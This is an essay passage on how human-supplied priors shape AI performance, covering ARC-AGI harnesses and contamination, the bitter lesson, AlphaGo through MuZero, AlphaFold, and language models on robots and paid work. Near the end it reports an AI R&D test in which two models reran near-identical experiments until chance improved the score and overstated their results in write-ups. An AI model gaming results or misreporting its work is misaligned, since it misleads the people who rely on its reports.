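The adapter that ARC Prize used for Astra has the same two features. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at the medium reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored over 98% at both settings. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. She also notes that news reports, including one in her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

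But her headline is overstated. With retained reasoning and summaries, Sol still scored only 38.3% on public games that are easier than the hidden ones where Astra scored 99.9%, so the model also made a large difference.

A harness is a prior that its builders supply. The replay program contains only complete solutions to 25 games. The adapter has no information about any game, and its only built-in assumption is that earlier thoughts will remain useful, which is true of almost any long task. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so discarding that reasoning puts them in a situation unlike their training. The adapter's 99.9% is therefore much better evidence of generality than the replay program's 100%.

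Many harnesses fall in between. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at only three games, then tested the harnesses on others. One from Duke University let the model search its own history by writing code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three the researchers had studied, so the example shows a prior that suited one new game and not another. The foundation concluded more broadly that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games, though the Duke harness worked on one of them. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox, who led the Duke work, and her co-authors won the 2026 paper prize for a method of this kind.

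The foundation originally planned to publish official scores without any harness, reasoning that a general system shouldn't need outside help, but it has since softened its position. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's reply to OpenAI, in which he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings "that are available to all API users". He acknowledged that this makes companies harder to compare, and asked them to report settings and costs clearly. This distinction seems right, because a setting developed for all customers can't contain much information about ARC.

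### Where the solvers got their priors

Language models acquire a prior from human text, which describes objects, containers and people's goals at length, along with much that is irrelevant to the puzzles. GPT-4o had this prior but scored only 5%, so the prior alone was not enough. Later models used it to propose rules, then checked the rules against the examples and tried again if they failed. When Astra played ARC-AGI-3, it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

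Some solvers use no text. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that matched it after an hour and a half of training on one graphics card. The transformer learned from the public puzzles and from the example pairs of the test puzzles. Vakde notes that every concept in the test also occurs in the training puzzles, so these networks still get much of their prior from the people who designed the puzzles to teach core knowledge.

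CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, starts from random weights, trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle. With 76,000 parameters, it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, about the same share as the hand-written operations of 2020 solved on a different set. It is the solver that most resembles a universal prior, but its designers also made the network equivariant to swapping colours and rotating the grids. It scored only 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Networks without pretraining have improved since, and Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that reached 35.69% on that benchmark in 2026.

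*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition entries in which coding agents built on an open language model write and test programs. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents independently wrote programs to transform the grids, and another agent reviewed their solutions. On ARC-AGI-3, the agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. The entries scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the public leaderboards. No one trained the model's weights on the test games, but some entries used weights that Frieder had trained on recordings of the agents at work. He attributes the results to many choices together, so nobody can say how much each source of prior knowledge contributed.

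In a coding agent, the programming language serves as the reference machine. Builders can also add an explicit preference for short programs. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had an agent write each game's rules as a Python program, check the program against everything it had observed, and simplify it. The prompts contained nothing about particular games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, used a similar method with several leading models. Their 99% somewhat overstates performance, because they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, these agents consider only the few programs that a language model suggests, so the model's prior determines which short programs they try.

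In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network. It has three parts: a measure of how well a program compresses the puzzle, an evolutionary search that varies promising programs, and hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge that guide the search. People can therefore read its priors line by line. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation, for about $0.000035 per puzzle. The 2025 competition winner, a neural system trained on large amounts of synthetic data, scored 24% on the private puzzles at $0.20 each. Case and Danger combined the two systems and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the hand-written priors apparently helped solve some puzzles that the neural system, with its learned priors, missed. A related program, AlexNot-ODE, recovers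 equations from measurements in physics and biology, which suggests that compression and search carry over to other fields even if the grid patterns don't.

### Contamination

Keeping test puzzles secret prevents a system from memorising their answers, but it can still become familiar with that kind of puzzle in training. Chollet and colleagues found evidence of this when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Its training had evidently included a lot of ARC data. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had done this deliberately, or how much it had raised the score.

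A developer could go further by having a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then training it on the successful reasoning and repeating this millions of times. The hidden puzzles would then resemble ones from training, much as a small table resembles the synthetic tables TabPFN was trained on. This is a legitimate way to give a system a prior, but a high score would show that the developers had covered this kind of puzzle well, not that the system could handle kinds they hadn't thought of.

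The foundation responded by hiding most of the new games. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which mostly use different mechanics, whereas ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. The foundation also leaves scores from the public games off its official leaderboard. These precautions make copying harder, but once the format was public, anyone could generate practice games in it. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months may reflect better general ability, practice on similar games, or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

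Results outside the benchmark make it unlikely that practice explains everything. Faisal reports that the organisers compare the skills ARC-AGI-3 requires with those behind recent work in mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Nobody could have trained a model on that proof beforehand, but mathematics has a vast literature, so the proof is weaker evidence about unfamiliar fields.

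### Tasks that suit people

Restricting tasks to core knowledge also makes them suit people. The foundation considered an ARC-AGI-3 game only if at least two of ten testers finished it, which favours games that match human expectations. Testers tried 414 candidate games, and 135 of them are in the final sets, though designers may have dropped some games for other reasons.

The scoring adds to the effect, because it compares each agent with human players. Dubey and colleagues redrew their game without its visual cues. If the same change to an ARC-AGI-3 level doubled the number of moves that people needed and left an agent's play unchanged, the agent's score for that level would quadruple, up to the cap. The ARC-AGI-3 paper states that human reasoning ability, unlike that of AI models, is not bound by domain knowledge. Dubey and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong.

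The organisers don't claim that their tasks are neutral. They define artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet argued in 2019 that any measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and the no-free-lunch theorems support him. If a test has to favour some priors, core knowledge is a sensible choice for comparing machines with people, since all people already have it. But a high score is then evidence of generality over tasks that people find natural. A learner with a different prior might be just as general over some other range of tasks and still fail the test, because three example pairs contain too little information to overcome an unsuitable prior.

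The foundation also looks for tasks that are hard for current AI, so a low score at launch partly reflects how it chose the tasks. Across tasks in general, the models that scored below 1% in March were not that far behind people. In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, when AI solves a benchmark, the designers still have to look for other such tasks before concluding that AGI has arrived.

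Faisal reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Specifying the allowed priors will probably be harder than it was for earlier versions. A puzzle designer chooses the puzzle's rule and can keep it within core knowledge, but nobody can list in advance everything that a new idea might draw on.

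## The record of systems built with more or less human knowledge

Engineers have rebuilt some AI systems many times, often with less human knowledge in each version. This record covers real problems over much longer periods than any experiment, but the evidence is messy. A new version usually comes with faster computers, more data, a better network and a team that learned from the last attempt, so we can rarely attribute an improvement to the removal of human knowledge alone. Most failures are also missing from the record, because a company that removes some knowledge and gets a worse program has little reason to publish the result.

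### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known reading of this record and gives four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Twenty years later, search and self-play had the same success in Go. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, features learned by networks replaced features designed by hand.

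Sutton concludes from these cases that researchers often build their knowledge into a system, and that this always helps in the short term. In the long run, he argues, progress levels off and the built-in knowledge can even hinder it. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning.

Cheaper computing alone doesn't make programs without expert knowledge overtake programs with it. Suppose expert knowledge makes a program as strong as four times the computing power would, and the price of computing halves every two years. After four years, a rival without the knowledge will be as strong as the expert program used to be, but the expert program can use the cheaper computing too and will still be ahead. The rival overtakes it only if the knowledge makes the program harder to scale, or if the experts spent time on knowledge that they could have spent on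 scaling. Sutton accepts that the two approaches needn't conflict and says only that they tend to in practice. His lesson is therefore as much a historical generalisation about how researchers behave as a claim about learning.

Sutton would have builders put in only "meta-methods", such as search and learning, that can discover the complexity of the world. He would leave out simple ideas about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, a list that overlaps heavily with Spelke's core knowledge. He isn't quite consistent about symmetries, since he praises modern vision networks for using only convolution and certain invariances, and convolution is a built-in symmetry. His chess example also involved more human knowledge than it seems to. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, scored positions on about 8,000 features that its makers at IBM had designed with advice from grandmasters.

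### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The game programs of the company DeepMind are probably the best evidence for Sutton, because their designers removed one human input after another.

| Program | Human input removed | Human input that remained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | | Human games, hand-designed features, rules, convolution, tree search | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, most hand-designed features | Rules, board symmetries, convolution, tree search | Beat the program that had beaten Lee 100–0 |
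| AlphaZero (2017) | Board symmetries | Rules, convolution, tree search | Won 61% of Go games against AlphaGo Zero, and beat leading programs at chess and shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules during the search | Legal moves in the current position, convolution, tree search | Matched AlphaZero at board games and set a record on 57 Atari video games |

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves. In each position, a tree search explored possible moves and replies, usually finding a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, and the improved network guided the next search. After three days of this training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo 100–0.

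DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. This network was better at predicting what professionals would play, but the self-taught version was beating it within 24 hours. This is close to a controlled comparison, and it supports Sutton's argument. The 100–0 score is weaker evidence because the network's design had changed too. DeepMind estimated that a newer type of network added over 600 points to the program's Elo rating, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A player rated 600 points above an opponent can expect to score about 97% of the points between them.

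DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that people had supplied the tree search, the convolutions, the rules, the shape of the board and a procedure that exploited its symmetries. He describes cognition as a function of innate algorithms, innate ways of representing the world, innate knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have only experience and a minimal learning rule. DeepMind's earlier Atari program was closer to that, since it was not given the rules of the games and had no tree search. Marcus suspects it would have failed at Go, and concludes that AlphaGo Zero is evidence for "building in the right stuff to begin with".

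He was right about what remained, but wrong to expect that a system for both board games and Atari would need more innate machinery than either kind of program had alone. Less than two years later, MuZero played both with less machinery than AlphaZero. One of its networks turns the current position into an internal description, and another predicts how each move will change that description, what reward will follow and who is likely to win. The program searches using these predictions, so it doesn't need the rules to look ahead.

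MuZero still used tree search, which has been harder to remove. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer to play blitz chess at grandmaster level without search. But it learned from positions scored by Stockfish, a powerful search program, so its training still depended on search.

Marcus also pointed out that a person who knows Go could play on a different size of board or try to lose on purpose, while AlphaZero would probably need retraining. MuZero likewise trained a separate network for each game. This line of systems produced a learning method that works on many games, some with quite different rules, but each trained network was specialized for one game.

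### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a prediction contest in 2020, had a median error of about 1 ångström along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. DeepMind had built a lot of geometry into the system. The last part of the network treated each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation, plus up to seven angles for the parts that can twist. Bond lengths were mostly fixed. Rotating the whole protein did not affect the network's attention, and training penalised impossible bonds and overlapping atoms.

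AlphaFold 3, from 2024, has none of AlphaFold 2's rigid bodies, twist angles or built-in rotation symmetry. It uses diffusion, a method common in image generators. During training, random noise is added to the known positions of atoms, and the network learns to recover the originals. To predict a structure, it starts from random positions and removes the noise in many small steps. The network learns the overall shape from removing heavy noise and the local chemistry from removing light noise, so the designers could drop the penalties for bad bonds. They replaced the rotation symmetry with randomly rotated training examples.

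AlphaFold 2 described each amino acid as a rigid body with seven angles. That suits the 20 standard amino acids, but DNA, drugs and other molecules would each have needed their own scheme. AlphaFold 3 instead predicts the coordinates of any atom in the same way. On a test of 428 proteins with small molecules attached, it placed the small molecule within 2 ångströms of the right position 76% of the time. Vina, a standard program for this task, did so about 52% of the time, even though it was given the protein's true shape.

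Removing the geometry also had drawbacks. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4% of its predictions on that test, although the correct form was part of its input. It also predicted orderly structures for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. Models in the AlphaFold 2 family show these stretches as long, loose ribbons, so DeepMind added some of their predictions to the training data. AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same, and so regained part of the older system's bias through its data.

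This doesn't show that the geometry built into AlphaFold 2 was useless. In tests, removing its rotation-invariant attention alone did little harm, but also removing the repeated refinement of its answer did a great deal. AlphaFold 3 kept another geometric idea, which updates the relationship between two parts of a molecule by considering each third part, because the distances among three points constrain one another. Both systems also learned from a public archive of well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

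### Human effort in other places

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that this kind of labour should be counted. He argues that people who stop building knowledge into a program put their intelligence into other things, such as network designs, training procedures, labelled data and specialised chips. His example is a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and can recognise red in different kinds of light. An engineer could build that ability into the network or collect enough labelled pictures to teach it, and Brooks counts both as building in knowledge. He wants researchers to compare the total cost of each solution, including electricity.

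Some of his other arguments look weaker now. He thought that making a network learn what convolution builds in would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude, but vision transformers trained on enough images needed less computation than convolutional networks. His accounting principle is still sound, and AlphaFold 3's training data illustrates it. But a total doesn't show how widely each contribution applies, which matters for generality. Deep Blue's features were useless for anything except chess, whereas a better chip or learning algorithm can help with tasks its designers never considered.

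### Specialists and generalists

Sutton and Brooks disagree about how much human knowledge to build into a system. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the bitter lesson but doubt that builders should aim for generality. They distinguish knowledge of a domain from focus on it. As computing grows, the builders of a protein-folding system will need to know less about proteins, but in their view the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. They recommend using different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

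Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people seem general to themselves only because they can't perceive their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, yet ordinary computer programs beat him easily. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has replied that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of all three. They propose judging a system by how quickly it learns new and useful skills, whether or not people have those skills.

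That is a sensible measure, but their case for specialisation is weaker. They appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which don't favour specialists, since a specialist also does no better than chance when every function is equally likely. They also argue that a fixed budget spread over endless tasks leaves almost nothing for each. Whether it does depends on how much the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 units of training. If 80 of those units teach something that all ten need, ten specialists use 1,000 units while one generalist uses 280. If the tasks share nothing, the generalist also needs 1,000, and if they interfere with each other, it needs more.

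AlphaFold is consistent with arguments for both specialised and general systems. AlphaFold 3 is still specialised for molecules, but it covers many more kinds of molecule than AlphaFold 2 and outperformed tools built for a single kind. Goldfeder and colleagues could reasonably reply that builders should specialise at the right level, but that level is hard to determine beforehand.

### Human text as a prior

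Large language models fit Sutton's argument only in part. They succeed through general learning and vast computing, and nobody writes grammar or physics into them by hand, but their training text contains an enormous amount of what people know and expect. AlphaGo learned from 30 million human positions, while DeepSeek-V3, a language model released in December 2024, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Sutton wrote that he wanted agents that can discover as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered". By that standard, pretraining on human text is a very large human prior, even though it enters through data and no builder chose most of its contents.

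David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in 2025 that AI should move beyond learning from human data. They think that good human data is running out, and that a system trained to imitate people will inherit their mistakes. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might explain them with Newton's mechanics. To improve on these explanations, a model would have to make predictions, act and observe the results. Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn over long periods from their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more, which software could check.

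The analogy with AlphaGo Zero is imperfect because in Go one side wins even if both play at random, so self-play gives useful feedback from the first game. A language agent that started from random output would almost never do anything worth rewarding. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token command is about one in 10^47. Training on human text makes useful attempts common enough for the agent to learn from feedback.

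Training on human data need not limit what a system can do, because it supplies a soft preference that search or further training can override. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move to which its network, trained on human games, assigned about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen by a human player. AlphaGo played it because its search found that the move was good. DeepSeek did something similar in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which started from DeepSeek-V3's pretrained weights. The company rewarded it mainly for correct answers and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's starting weights had been trained on trillions of tokens of human writing, so despite its name, it is closer to the original AlphaGo than to AlphaGo Zero.

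### Language models and robots

If text and later training give models a broad prior, they should be able to handle some tasks that are very different from writing. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

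The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 simulated attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing melodies on a toy piano, doing sums on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Results on physical robots are improving fast. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company XDOF ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra had averaged 19.6%, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index, in which general language models now rank first and second,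 ahead of every system designed to control robots. This weakens the claim that specialized systems do better, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

The software between model and robot is again part of the prior. Anthropic found that its models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could finish real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. More human structure doesn't always help. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) let GPT-6 Astra steer a two-armed robot directly from camera images, and it succeeded in 90% of attempts at picking out objects, against 30% for conventional control software. When it had to choose from a menu of ready-made motions, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier version of the task. A trained controller probably supplies balance and coordination that text hardly describes, while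 a fixed menu prevents the model from adjusting a movement that is slightly off. Nobody outside the companies knows how much robot data these models had already trained on, so the results are better evidence that the models can handle a wide range of tasks than that they can handle tasks their developers hadn't foreseen.

### Paid work and new research

The Remote Labor Index tests a wider range of work. It consists of 240 paid freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to animation, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. In October 2025 the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reports that the record then rose to 4.17% and, by July 2026, to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5. In November Anthropic announced a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about double the scores of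 Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were both around 21%.

By July the harness also included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models had $50. These changes make it hard to say how much of the rise came from the models, but the system as a whole clearly became useful for much more work in a year. All the projects are kinds of work that people already do and write about, and a prior from human text should help most with such work.

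The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported scores of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in the later test fully met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are almost level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so a benchmark score can be a poor guide to performance on work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

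Text can supply even less of what invention requires. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to devise a training method as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training, and the model seems to have copied it from earlier techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

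The comparison covers only one invention, and it is hard on the models because the human method comes from a successful paper, while most researchers' attempts don't lead to one. But a lack of ideas wasn't the only obstacle. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had apparently learned about the human method in training, and Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper itself in a separate run. None of the three matched the paper's result.
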